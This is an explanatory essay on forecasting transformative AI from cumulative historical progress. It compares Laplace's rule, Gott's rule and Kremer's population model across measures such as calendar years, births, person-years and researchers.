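# How to measure cumulative progress when forecasting transformative AI from historical growth

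## How a record of past progress becomes a forecast

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world economy about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Most forecasts of its arrival are based on what current systems can do, how fast they are improving, and how much computing power a better one would need. A smaller group of forecasts derives a probability only from how much progress has occurred without transformative AI and how fast further progress is accumulating.

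The share of past progress that falls in the present depends heavily on how progress is measured. A life of 100 years covers 0.033% of the 300,000 years of human history, but about 7% of all the humans who have ever lived are alive now. The share is larger still when measured by economic output. Gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world economy produces in a year, rose from about 40 trillion dollars to about 120 trillion in some four decades, so roughly two thirds of the entire historical rise in yearly output happened within part of one lifetime. On a logarithmic scale, which counts every doubling equally, those decades account for about 20% of the rise. These figures come from *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten that responds to deBoer's *The Temporal Copernican Principle*. Karnofsky's *Forecasting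 transformative AI* similarly observes that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history.

A transformation of the economy in the next few decades seems outlandish to someone who measures history in years, but rather ordinary to someone who measures it in output, because most output is recent.

### The outside view

Forecasts of this kind take what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called the outside view, which judges a case by the record of similar cases and ignores its particulars. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, works out this approach in detail. It forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956,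 the year of the Dartmouth conference that founded AI as a field. Once a year, this person is told only the inputs to AI research and that AGI does not exist yet. Davidson asks what probability they should give to AGI by some later date. Epoch AI's guide to the report, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), contrasts this with Ajeya Cotra's forecast from biological anchors, which takes an inside view by estimating how much computation it would take to train a transformative system.

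The person in isolation has no idea how close the researchers are to AGI. Progress in this sense measures how much history has passed, not how much work remains. Where the distance to a goal can be measured directly, Davidson thinks forecasters should normally use that measure. For example, the number of transistors on a chip has risen at a fairly steady rate, so forecasters can extend the trend to estimate when it will pass a given threshold.

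Every forecast in this family has three steps. First, the forecaster picks a measure of progress (years, births, output, or doublings of the economy) and a start date, then adds up the measure from that date to the present to get the cumulative total. Second, the forecaster chooses a prior, a probability distribution over how much progress the event needs, before taking into account that the event has not happened. Third, the forecaster converts progress into dates by predicting how fast the measure will grow. This is trivial for calendar years but a substantive prediction for any other measure, and if growth stalls, the forecast dates move later.

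The start date needs defending too. Davidson looks for a moment before which failure is very little evidence about the chance of success afterwards. In a later post, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, he describes this as the moment when the event became markedly more likely. For example, a building cannot collapse before it is built, and two countries cannot fight a nuclear war until both have nuclear weapons. Where no moment stands out, he suggests trying several and averaging.

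### From a success rate to a probability

The standard prior goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. Using the raw frequency of sunrises would make the next one certain even after three days, which cannot be right. Laplace assumed that each day is a trial with the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and that before the first day every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Updating on N sunrises then gives a chance of (N + 1)/(N + 2) for the next one, a result known as the rule of succession. For an event that has failed to happen in N trials, the chance on the next trial is 1/(N + 2), which is the raw frequency after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

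Davidson applies the rule to AGI as a first pass, mainly to criticize it. By 2020 the field had gone 64 years without success, so the rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year. The chance of no success in the sixteen years after 2020 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81. The rule therefore gives about a 20% probability of AGI by 2036.

When a quantity builds up continuously, a rate is easier to work with than separate trials. Let $M_0$ be the cumulative total today and $M_1$ the total at some later date. Suppose that each unit of progress has the same small chance of causing the event, given that it has not happened yet, and call this chance the success rate, $\lambda$. The probability that the event does not happen during $M$ units of progress is then $e^{-\lambda M}$.

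Nobody knows $\lambda$, so give it a flat prior, with the same weight on every positive value. (Such a prior adds up to infinity and so is not a proper probability distribution, but any stretch of history without the event repairs that.) After $M_0$ units without the event, Bayes' rule multiplies the flat prior by $e^{-\lambda M_0}$. Scaled so that it adds up to 1, the updated distribution is $M_0 e^{-\lambda M_0}$: high success rates have become implausible, while low ones remain in play. To find the chance that the event still fails to happen while the total grows from $M_0$ to $M_1$, average over what $\lambda$ might be:

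$$\int_0^\infty M_0\, e^{-\lambda M_0}\, e^{-\lambda (M_1 - M_0)}\, d\lambda = \frac{M_0}{M_1}$$

The chance that the event does happen before the total reaches $M_1$ is what remains:

$$P = 1 - \frac{M_0}{M_1}$$

With calendar years counted from 1956, $M_0$ is 64 and $M_1$ is 80, so the formula gives Davidson's 20%. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) derive the same formula by dividing Laplace's trials into ever shorter ones and taking the limit. They also derive it from a simplified version of Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that favours hypotheses with short descriptions.

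The probability reaches one half when $M_1$ is twice $M_0$, so at any point the event has an even chance of arriving before cumulative progress doubles. The median is the right summary here because the distribution has such a long tail that the expected amount of further progress is infinite. The formula also approaches 1 as $M_1$ grows, so it doesn't allow for the event being impossible. A forecaster who wants to allow for that has to add the possibility separately, as Davidson does by assigning an initial 10% probability to AGI never being achievable.

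Many of the candidate measures grow roughly exponentially, and for these the formula simplifies. If the total doubles every $D$ years, then after $T$ years it stands at $M_0 \times 2^{T/D}$. The $M_0$ cancels, and

$$P = 1 - 2^{-T/D}$$

The median wait is one doubling time. After two doubling times the probability is 75%, after three it is 87.5%. At growth of 3% a year the doubling time is about 23 years, so a forecaster whose cumulative total grows at that pace gives even odds on the event within 23 years. (The total keeps pace with the yearly figure only after a long spell of steady growth. If growth has sped up, the total lags for a while and takes longer to double.)

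The length of the record does not affect this result, which is surprising for a method meant for learning from a record of failure. This happens because the chance of the event in the coming year, if it has not happened by then, is roughly the percentage by which the cumulative total will grow in that year. For someone counting calendar years since 1956, one more year adds about 1.5% to a total of 64, and this percentage shrinks as the years accumulate. If the total instead grows by 3% a year, the chance stays at about 3%, even after another century of failure.

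### Units and measures

Laplace's rule in its original form is flawed because its forecast depends on how the record is divided into trials. Sevilla and Erdil illustrate this with two seismologists in an invented region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. Ada treats the decade as one trial and finds a 2/3 chance that the next decade will also be quiet. Byron treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or about 52%. Their forecasts differ because each unintentionally adopted a different prior. The rule assumes a 50% chance of an earthquake on the first trial, whether that trial lasts a year or a decade, so before seeing any data, Ada gave a quiet decade a probability of 1/2 and Byron gave it 1/11.

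The continuous formula does not have this problem because it depends only on the ratio of $M_0$ to $M_1$, which has no units. Ten years out of twenty is the same ratio as 120 months out of 240, so both seismologists get 1/2. A flat prior on the rate per year is also a flat prior on the rate per month. Davidson calls a change of trial "trivial" if it leaves the ratio of the numbers of trials in any two periods unchanged, as switching from years to months does.

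Swapping years for output fails that test, because a recent decade contains far more of the world's output than a Stone Age decade but the same number of years. Suppose, using made-up round numbers, that humans have existed for 300,000 years, and that the world economy's cumulative output doubles every 25 years and has doubled 20 times since the start date. The chance of the event in the next 25 years then depends on the measure. Measured in years, the total goes from 300,000 to 300,025, and the chance is less than one in ten thousand. Measured in output, the total doubles, and the chance is 50%. Measured in doublings of output, the total goes from 20 to 21, and the chance is a little under 5%. Counting doublings means taking the logarithm of output, which changes the measure, but counting tenfold increases instead would change only the logarithm's unit and give the same chance.

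The choice of measure therefore has to be justified separately from the mathematics. The formula assumes that every unit carries the same chance of the event, which is a claim about the world. Astral Codex Ten, adapting an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord, sorts events by the kind of unit for which this assumption might be true. Asteroid strikes are equally likely in any century, so the unit is calendar time. Anyone ever born is about equally likely to be the greatest playwright in history, so the unit is a person. An invention such as nuclear weapons depends on earlier inventions, so the natural units are technological and economic advances, although these are much harder to measure than years or births.

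Technology has improved so much that the chance of building AGI cannot have been constant per calendar year, so a framework that assumes it was would be wrong. But the chance can still be constant per unit of something else, and a forecaster sets that unit by choosing a measure of progress. Davidson shows how much this choice matters when he tries a start date of 5000 BC, on the theory that people have wanted to automate their work since society began. Nearly 7,000 calendar years of failure before 1956 push the probability of AGI by 2036 down to about 0.2%. He thinks this is misleading because a year in antiquity held much less technological progress than a modern one. When he weights each year by population, by percentage growth in GWP or by a proxy for technological progress, the years before 1956 count as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the probability under Laplace's prior rises to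 between 5% and 7%.

### Other priors on the rate

The flat prior is also a choice, and Sevilla and Erdil regard it as aggressive because it makes very low success rates unlikely from the outset. They advise against the formula when the record is much shorter than the period to forecast. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on chances close to 0 and close to 1, on the idea that many events are either almost certain to happen or almost certain not to. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* gives the chance of heads on the next coin flip under this prior, after $h$ heads and $t$ tails, as $(h + \tfrac{1}{2})/(h + t + 1)$. This rule starts with half an imaginary success instead of Laplace's one, so the estimate falls faster as failures accumulate. After 64 failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/130, compared with 1/66 under Laplace's rule.

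For a continuous rate, the Jeffreys prior gives each value of $\lambda$ a weight proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, and the same integral as before leads to

$$P = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{M_0}{M_1}}$$

This prior lowers the probability of AGI by 2036 from 20% to about 11%. The total now has to quadruple for the event to have a 50% chance of having happened, so the median wait is three times the history to date, or two doubling times if the total grows exponentially. Davidson says that after Y years of waiting, this prior leads us to expect "another 2Y years", but 2Y is the reciprocal of the expected success rate, and the median is 3Y.

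Moving from the flat prior to the Jeffreys prior at most halves the probability, because the second formula equals the first divided by $1 + \sqrt{M_0/M_1}$, which lies between 1 and 2. By comparison, switching from years to output in the made-up example above multiplied the probability by about 6,000. A prior that draws on knowledge of comparable projects can lower the probability much more than the Jeffreys prior does. Laplace's rule would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance of AGI in their first year, and Davidson's main correction is to replace that figure with a far lower first-trial probability.

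## Counting calendar years

The calendar year is the simplest measure of progress, and it gives the lowest forecasts when the count starts with the origin of our species. In 2024 the essayist Freddie deBoer used it to dispute the historian Yuval Noah Harari's claim that AI would soon bring about the most consequential revolution in history.

### The temporal Copernican principle

In cosmology, the Copernican principle holds that humans do not observe the universe from a privileged place. DeBoer argues that we should not assume we live at a privileged time either. He says modern humans have existed for about 250,000 years, give or take 50,000. He assumes they will last another 50,000, which he considers conservative, for a total of 300,000. If Harari lives to 100, and the most important period in human history is equally likely to fall anywhere in the total span, the chance that it falls within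 Harari's lifetime is 100 in 300,000. DeBoer gives this as 0.33%, but the correct figure is 0.033%, or one in 3,000, as Astral Codex Ten points out.

The slip makes deBoer's case look ten times weaker than his premises imply. Other adjustments matter less. Assuming a span of a million years, which he thinks possible, lowers the chance to 0.01%. If the important period lasts a century instead of a moment, the chance roughly doubles, because a life can overlap either end of it. The argument depends on the premise that every year is equally likely to be the important one, which deBoer doesn't defend separately.

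He also assumes that people overrate their own time because they experience everything from inside it. He allows that some generation could live at a special moment, but says this is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence. To get from one in 3,000 to even odds, the evidence would have to be about 3,000 times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false.

### Where the premise holds

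Scott Alexander tests the premise against past events in his reply on Astral Codex Ten. Humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. That was 41 years before Alexander wrote. If such near-misses were spread evenly over 300,000 years, the chance that the worst one fell in the last 41 would be about one in 7,000. Alexander argues that the biggest climate shock also falls within deBoer's lifetime. His joke about "three-in-a-thousand coincidences" repeats an error he had just corrected.

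The climate example is weaker than the Petrov one. Alexander concedes in a footnote that a change about 130,000 years ago was larger, though it took several thousand years, and he claims only that today's change is at least the biggest of the past few millennia. He also chose both examples knowing they were recent, and both are products of industrial technology, so they hardly count as independent coincidences. But the Petrov case is enough on its own, since nobody in the Stone Age had weapons that could end the species. As Alexander says, new apocalyptic weapons were more likely to appear in the 20th century than between 184,500 BC and 184,400 BC.

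DeBoer's premise fits only one of Alexander's three types of event: those spread evenly over calendar years, such as asteroid strikes. The chance that the biggest strike in human history comes during a given lifetime really is about 0.03%, which Alexander gives as the reason most people who study existential risk do not worry much about asteroids in the near term.

Alexander offers no impact data, but the reason for counting years for asteroid strikes is fairly clear. Strikes depend on orbits, which human history has not affected. If someone shuffled the last 3,000 centuries, they could not use the strike record to restore the order. Statisticians call such a series exchangeable, and its largest event is equally likely to fall in any century. Large volcanic eruptions should behave much the same. But years are the right measure only for the strike itself, because the number of deaths depends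 on how many people are alive and the chance of deflecting an asteroid depends on technology.

Inventions are not exchangeable, since each depends on earlier ones, and Alexander treats the singularity the same way. He estimates a chance of about 30% per lifetime of a singularity in the economist Robin Hanson's sense, a change in the economy as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Alexander bases this estimate on the share of technological and economic growth that falls within one lifetime. As a check, he notes that the industrial revolution was only three or four lifetimes ago. His figure is about 900 times deBoer's, partly because the two estimates concern different events. A person is much more likely to live through a change of a size seen twice before than through the single most important period of all time.

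Alexander also thinks that deBoer gives low priors too much weight. The prior probability of being born in Los Angeles is only 0.05%, but seeing the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward is enough to overcome it. This is true, but it doesn't address the psychological premise. The sign is strong evidence because babies born elsewhere don't see it, but people in ordinary centuries may well have also thought they were living at a turning point.

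### Ord's original argument

Alexander adapted an argument that Toby Ord made in reply to *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill 2019). In that essay, MacAskill reached an even lower prior than deBoer's. He calls a time influential if someone trying to improve the long-run future could do a lot with a given amount of resources then. If civilization lasts n centuries, he gives each century a prior of 1/n of being the most influential. A rough guess of a million centuries to come makes the prior one in a million, or one in 100,000 if only the first tenth of them are serious candidates.

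MacAskill also quantifies the psychological worry by assuming that people in an unremarkable century have a 1% chance of seeing what looks like strong evidence that theirs is the most influential. He thinks this is conservative, given how momentous the Reformation or the world wars must have seemed at the time. Such evidence can then favour the claim by a factor of at most 100, which would raise a prior probability of one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. The same factor would raise deBoer's one in 3,000 to about 3%.

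In a comment on MacAskill's post, Ord raises two objections to the prior. The first is that it stays level up to an arbitrary end point, whereas Ord thinks a prior over a series that extends indefinitely into the future should decline with time. Events such as extinction or a permanent lock-in of values can happen only once, so an early occurrence rules out a later one. Ord therefore uses the rule of succession. *Homo sapiens* has gone about 2,000 centuries without such an event, so the chance in the next century is one in 2,002, or about half that under the Jeffreys prior, which he prefers.

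Ord's second objection is to measuring history in calendar years. He would count completed lifetimes instead. By his estimate, about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so the chance of a pivotal event in the next century rises to one in 20, or one in 40 under the Jeffreys prior. Ord compares only years and people in his comment, and does not address Alexander's third type, in which events are spread over technological and economic advances.

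Changing the prior raises MacAskill's one in 100,000 to one in 2,000, a factor of 50, and changing the clock then raises it by another factor of 100. DeBoer uses a level prior like MacAskill's, but his one in 3,000 is close to Ord's year-based figure because he assumes a short future, so that most of his 300,000 years have already passed.

MacAskill replies that the rule of succession gives absurd results for superlatives. The first human would have had to assign a 50% chance to being the strongest person who would ever live, even knowing that billions would follow. If exactly three people will ever live, the rule gives only a 3/4 chance that one of them is the most influential person ever, though one of them must be. Ord largely accepts this. He would use the rule only where the total population is radically unknown or where an early occurrence prevents later ones. He also objects that MacAskill's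 prior would assign almost no probability to extinction in the next century before anyone had looked at the risks.

The arrival of transformative AI has the structure Ord requires, because it can happen for the first time only once. Whether a period is DeBoer's "most important period" depends on everything that comes after it. If AI transformed the economy in the 2040s and a later technology transformed it even more in the year 5000, Harari would be wrong about the most important period in history, but a forecaster who had predicted transformative AI would still be right.

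### The view from 1810, 1860 and 1910

In *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, deBoer answers that Alexander's scheme would have given someone in the 1810s, 1860s or 1910s just as much reason to think they lived in extraordinary times. Yet Alexander seems to think the present matters more than those decades did.

Suppose that three people born in 1810, 1860 and 1910 each live for 100 years, and that each assigns a 30% chance to a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution within their lifetime. The first lived through such a change if we count the industrial revolution, which was still spreading. The other two saw rapid growth but no further change on that scale. One success in three is about what forecasts of 30% should produce. Even if we don't count the industrial revolution, the chance of three failures in a row is 34%, and because the lives overlap, they are not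 three independent tests. The record therefore gives little reason to reject the 30% estimate.

The year count does worse. If all three had used 0.033%, the chance of at least one success would have been about 0.1%. DeBoer's own account of the period further weakens his case. He says American infant mortality was about 15% in the 1910s, 2.6% in 1960 and 0.6% in 2010, and he thinks daily life changed far more between about 1870 and 1970 than it has since. He concludes that technological growth has slowed, but that is an argument about a different measure. By deBoer's standards, someone in 1910 who used the Copernican argument to dismiss the idea that they would live through extraordinary changes would have been wrong.

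The objection succeeds against anyone who uses this method to argue that the present is unique. If every generation since 1810 gets roughly the same chance, the method gives no reason to favour ours. Similar chances are coherent for the first arrival of something, because each generation's chance is conditional on the event not having happened yet. But ten successive generations cannot each have a 30% chance of living in the most important period in history, since the chances would add up to 300%.

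### Gott's rule

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had already put the temporal Copernican idea in a general form in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). He assumed only that the reader is a random intelligent observer and derived, with 95% confidence, that our species' total lifespan will be between 0.2 and 8 million years.

Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, goes through the reasoning. If you observe something at a moment that isn't special, the fraction of its life that has already passed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. There is a 95% chance that this fraction lies between 1/40 and 39/40. At 1/40, the remaining life is 39 times as long as the past, and at 39/40 it is 1/39 as long. A species that is 200,000 years old can therefore expect between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. More generally, the chance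 that something lasts at least another Y times its present age is

$$\frac{1}{1+Y}$$

Here the thing observed is the stretch of history without transformative AI, which has lasted $M_0$ years. For it to last until the total reaches $M_1$ years, Y has to be $(M_1 - M_0)/M_0$. Substituting this gives $M_0/M_1$, the same probability of no event that the flat prior on the success rate produces.

Gott's rule does not apply at special moments. Gott wouldn't use it at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests are there to see it begin. This exception may matter for AI. People ask when transformative AI will arrive largely because AI has started to improve quickly, so they are hardly asking at a random moment.

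Gott tested the rule on the 313 world leaders in power on the day his 1993 paper appeared. By his count, the 95% interval was right in 295 cases and wrong in 17, with one undecided. The physicist Carlton Caves argues in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000) that the upper limits are so high that anyone could have matched this success without any analysis. The real test is whether the high probabilities the rule assigns to very long futures are correct. For example, it gave Gott, at 46, a one in three chance of living past 139.

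*Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) describes a bet on this point that Caves proposed to Gott in 1999. Caves found six dogs more than ten years old and offered to bet 1,000 dollars on each, at two to one in Gott's favour, that it would not live to twice its age. Gott declined. All six dogs had died by 2008. Gott defends the rule by saying that it works for a random dog, and that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition.

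Caves thinks that this defence gives the game away. A random position within a lifetime is a fair assumption about something whose age you don't know. Once you know its age, the forecast depends on your prior for total lifetimes, after removing those shorter than the present age. This yields Gott's rule only if the prior density for a lifetime T is proportional to $1/T^2$, which is the right choice when no time scale can be identified. The flat prior on the success rate implies this same density:

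$$\int_0^\infty \lambda\, e^{-\lambda T}\, d\lambda = \frac{1}{T^2}$$

A forecaster who uses the formula $1 - M_0/M_1$ with calendar years therefore claims to know nothing about how many years the event should take, which is plainly false in the case of dogs.

Caves's criticism limits the rule, but age is still relevant. Kierland and Monton (2005), in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, fault some of Gott's details but defend his main insight that, in many circumstances, the longer a process has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. In an example of theirs that Gott quotes, an astronaut lands on a planet of geysers, each with a clock showing how long it has been erupting. Knowing nothing else, the astronaut should expect a geyser that started ten years ago to outlast one that started ten minutes ago.

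The longer the geyser has lasted, the longer we can expect it to continue, even if it doesn't become more stable with age. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that this holds when the chance of ending is constant, provided that the observer is uncertain how large it is, because a long past is evidence that the chance was low all along. The yearly chance of building transformative AI has not been constant, so hundreds of thousands of years without it show only that Stone Age people were unlikely to build it.

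### The start date

One remedy is to start the count after those years. MacAskill raises this as an objection to Ord and lists possible starting points, from the origin of mammals to the start of the information age. The table applies the formula to transformative AI from 2026, using deBoer's estimate for the age of our species and a round figure for the first cities.

| Start of the count | Years elapsed | Chance within 25 years | Chance within 100 years | Even odds by |
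|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of our species | 250,000 | 0.01% | 0.04% | about the year 252,000 |
| First cities | 6,000 | 0.4% | 1.6% | about the year 8000 |
| Dartmouth conference, 1956 | 70 | 26% | 59% | 2096 |

Every row uses the same event, unit and prior, yet the probability of the event within 25 years varies by a factor of about 2,600. Uncertainty about the exact age of the species has a much smaller effect, since replacing 250,000 years with 200,000 or 300,000 changes the first row's probabilities by at most a quarter.

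Choosing a start date assumes that the yearly chance of success has been roughly what it is now since that date, which rules out the origin of our species. The first cities had specialized workers and soon had writing, but they were thousands of years away from electricity. By 1956 there were computers and people trying to make them think, so that date is much easier to defend.

However, starting the count late makes the formula far too optimistic in the early years, as it was for the Dartmouth researchers. Ord, in his exchange with MacAskill, suggests avoiding this by first estimating how long the event would have been expected to take to reach a 50% chance, then using the rule of succession only to update that estimate as time passes without the event. This requires some knowledge of the event, which counting years was supposed to make unnecessary.

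MacAskill argues that a level prior handles arbitrary boundaries better. He says the chance of being the funniest person in Scotland should differ from the chance of being the funniest in the world, because these are separate questions. That reasoning works for superlatives, but whether transformative AI will arrive by 2051 is a single question, and the table has three answers to it. A level prior also needs an end date, which is no easier to choose. DeBoer picked 50,000 years from now, while MacAskill started from a trillion years and a 0.01% chance of surviving that long.

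Choosing a start date amounts to giving every earlier year a weight of zero and every later year a weight of one. If the weights rise gradually instead, the start date matters far less. For example, if a measure's cumulative total had always doubled every 23 years, only about an eighth of today's total would date from before the 1956 Dartmouth conference. The chance of the event in the next 23 years would then be 50% counting from the origin of the species and 53% counting from the conference.

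## Counting people

Counting people instead of years gives recent times more weight, because far more people are alive now than in any earlier period. But forecasters can use at least three totals: the number of humans ever born, the person-years they have lived, and the much smaller number of people able to do research. These totals grow at such different speeds that the estimated chance of transformative AI within 25 years ranges from about 3% to about 70%, depending on which one is used.

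### Births, person-years and researchers

The usual estimate of how many people have ever been born comes from the Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, which puts the total at 117 billion by 2022. The 8 billion people alive that year were 6.8% of the total. Demographic data cover less than 1% of human existence, so the Bureau assumes a population for a handful of dates, steady growth between them, and a birth rate for each period. Nearly half of the estimated births fall before the year 1, and the Bureau says we know little about the population of that era.

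In 2019 the Population Reference Bureau still put the total number of people ever born at 108 billion. Most of the increase since then comes from adding about 8 billion births before 50,000 BCE. The Bureau's figure for births between 50,000 and 8000 BCE, 1.1 billion, looks too low. The Bureau has the population rising from 2 million to 5 million over that period, which at its own birth rate implies about 11 billion births. The published number is what the method gives for a population that starts with two people, so it may be left over from an older version of the table. Correcting it would raise the total to about 127 billion.

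The birth rate matters more. The Bureau assumes 80 births a year per 1,000 people up to the year 1, about twice what counts as a high rate today, because it thinks life expectancy was only 10 to 12 years. Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026), an unsigned recount, finds no documented population with such a low life expectancy for long. Census papyri from Roman Egypt suggest 20 to 25 years. Using 24 years for farming populations, it estimates 66 billion births, with a range of 54 to 83 billion, so nearly 13% of everyone ever born is alive now. Its population figures for before 10,000 BC are mostly guesses made with an AI model, but that period supplies under 5% of the births, so the guesses hardly affect the total. The case against such short lives is convincing, and the familiar estimate of 7% is probably too low.

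Person-years avoid this dispute because they depend on how many people were alive, not on how quickly new people replaced them. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *the funnel of human experience* (2018) adds up the population of every year since 50,000 BC and gets 1.65 trillion person-years, half of them after 1309. People alive in 2018 had lived 15% of the total. The birth figures and birth rates in Random Lives imply a similar total of roughly 1.8 trillion.

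The evidence on researchers is much poorer. Eukaryote Writes Blog repeats a claim that 90% of all the people who ever earned a PhD are still alive. If PhD holders live for about 50 years after their degree, only a tenth of all PhDs were awarded more than 50 years ago, so the total has grown tenfold since then, doubling about every 15 years. The estimate is rough, and a PhD is an imperfect measure of who is a researcher (Newton and Darwin had none), but the number of researchers has clearly grown much faster than the population.

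The table gives the chance of transformative AI within 25 years of 2026, using the flat prior on the success rate. The figures for births and person-years are based on the yearly addition staying at its present level, and those for PhDs on the total continuing to double every 15 years.

| Measure | Total so far | Added per year | Time to double | Chance within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Births, high estimate | 118 billion | 135 million | 870 years | 2.8% |
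| Births, low estimate | 66 billion | 133 million | 500 years | 4.8% |
| Person-years | 1.7 trillion | 8.3 billion | 210 years | 11% |
| PhDs | not known | about 5% of the total | 15 years | about 70% |

Cumulative person-years grow proportionally faster than cumulative births because people now live much longer. A newborn today adds about as many person-years as three newborns did in the ancient world.

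Given these numbers, Ord's estimate of a one in 20 chance of a pivotal event in the next century also seems too low by his own method. He used the share of all people ever born who are alive now, but a century at present rates would add 13.5 billion births, which makes the chance about 10%. He also suggested in his comment that "century" could mean a trillion person-years. Adding that to the 1.7 trillion person-years lived so far gives a 37% chance.

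The start date matters less when counting people than when counting calendar years. By the Bureau's figures, the time before 50,000 BCE makes up nearly three quarters of our species' history but only 7% of births. Ord pointed this out in the discussion under *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*. Moving the start from the Bureau's date for the origin of our species, 190,000 BCE, to the Dartmouth conference multiplies the 25-year chance by about 2,000 for calendar years, but only by about ten for births and three for person-years.

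### Kremer's model

The causal argument for counting people is that each person might have a useful idea. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned this into a model of economic history. The model relies on ideas being nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much for everyone else. Inventing the plough takes the same effort whether a thousand farmers or a billion will use it. If each person is equally likely to invent something, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and everyone can use them all.

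Let $A$ be the level of technology, $p$ the population and $g$ the research productivity of an average person. Kremer assumes that technology grows at a rate proportional to population:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = g\,p$$

Here $\dot A$ is the speed at which technology improves. Adding up both sides from time $t_0$ to time $t_1$ gives

$$\ln\frac{A_1}{A_0} = g\int_{t_0}^{t_1} p\,dt$$

The integral on the right is the number of person-years lived between the two dates. In this model, every person-year raises technology by the same percentage. This is a reason to measure progress in person-years rather than births, since an infant who dies within weeks counts as a full birth but has no time to invent anything.

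Kremer adds Malthus's assumption that technology limits population. Better farming feeds more people, who have more ideas. The population's percentage growth rate is therefore proportional to its size, which produces hyperbolic growth. In Kremer's data, population grew by about 0.0003% a year a million years ago, 0.06% around the year 1 and 2% in the 1960s. This broadly matches the prediction until recent decades, when growth slowed despite a record population.

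However, the forecasting formula requires every person-year to have the same chance of producing transformative AI, while Kremer's model implies only that every person-year improves technology by the same percentage. The two are equivalent if each percentage gain is equally likely to be the one that makes transformative AI possible, but nothing in population history establishes that it is.

Nor is the percentage itself secure. The economist Charles Jones proposed a more general equation, which Kremer also considers:

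$$\dot A = g\,p\,A^{\phi}$$

With $\phi = 1$, the general equation is Kremer's original model. With $\phi = 0$, each person-year adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, so total person-years would track the level of technology rather than its logarithm. Kremer finds that the long record of population fits the general equation too, so a forecaster cannot use that record to determine whether person-years measure the level or the logarithm.

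### Isolated societies

Technology spreads between countries, so the model does not predict that populous countries will be richer or more advanced. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but could use inventions from all over the world. A fair test has to compare societies that had no contact with one another.

Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* describes how the end of the last ice age separated the Old World, the Americas and Australia around 12,000 years ago, and how Kremer compared their technology in 1500, just after Columbus restored contact. The Old World had the most land and the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with cities and elaborate calendars, followed by mainland Australia, where people lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmania lacked even boomerangs, bone needles and spear-throwers. On Flinders Island, with only about 680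 square kilometres of land, the last inhabitants died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut them off, according to the Kremer passage in Collins's *More people, more ideas*.

The ranking matches the model's prediction, but it covers only five places, which also differed in climate, crops and animals. A ranking cannot show that technology grew in proportion to population.

A different problem is that small populations may lose skills. Tasmania's first settlers arrived with sophisticated tools, but by the 18th century their descendants were hunting with rocks and crude clubs. Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012) quotes an account of a model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who concluded that the population, about 4,000 in the 18th century, had at some point become too small to pass on complex skills. Over 10,000 years of isolation, a population of that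 size would have lived 40 million person-years and ended up with worse technology. The world now accumulates that many in under two days. If small groups lose ideas as well as create them, prehistoric person-years should count for less than modern ones, and the 11% in the table is too low.

### Why Britain?

A natural objection to Kremer is that industrialization began in Britain, although China and India each had many times Britain's population. Britain had roughly 1% of the world's people in 1800, so if everyone on Earth had been equally likely to start the industrial revolution, the chance of it starting in Britain would have been only about 1%.

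Kremer's more general model can accommodate this because it lets research productivity rise with income. He cites the low research productivity of poor, populous countries such as China and India. A larger population then supplies more potential inventors but makes each of them poorer, because they share the same land. If land receives a third of all income, the lost productivity outweighs the extra inventors only if a person's chance of inventing something rises faster than the cube of their income. Even then, Kremer argues, population and technology should rise together over the long run. In a Malthusian world, better technology leads to more people at roughly the same income, so each person's research productivity stays level while the number of inventors grows.

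Britain could also draw on ideas from other countries. The objection is therefore decisive against forecasts of where a breakthrough will happen, but much weaker against forecasts of when the world as a whole will achieve one.

Kremer concedes that economic and political institutions may explain most of the variation in research output between countries and over short periods. A 25-year forecast covers a very short period compared with a model that starts a million years ago, so the number of researchers and their productivity probably matter more to it than total population. That is a reason to count researchers, and for AI perhaps only AI researcher-years.

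### A random member of humanity

Another argument for counting people, which does not depend on ideas, uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's self-sampling assumption that you should reason as if you were a random member of all the observers in some group, such as all humans. A random year in our species' history is very unlikely to fall in the present century, but a random human born so far has a 7% to 13% chance of being alive today. Anyone who reasons this way should not be very surprised to live in a crowded and eventful time.

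This argument can apply where Kremer's does not, because the self-sampling assumption is about who observes an event and Kremer's model is about what causes it. For example, a larger population does not make an asteroid strike more likely, so there is no causal reason to count people when forecasting one. But a random human is more likely to live in a century with many people than in one with few, so the self-sampling assumption still gives a reason to count them.

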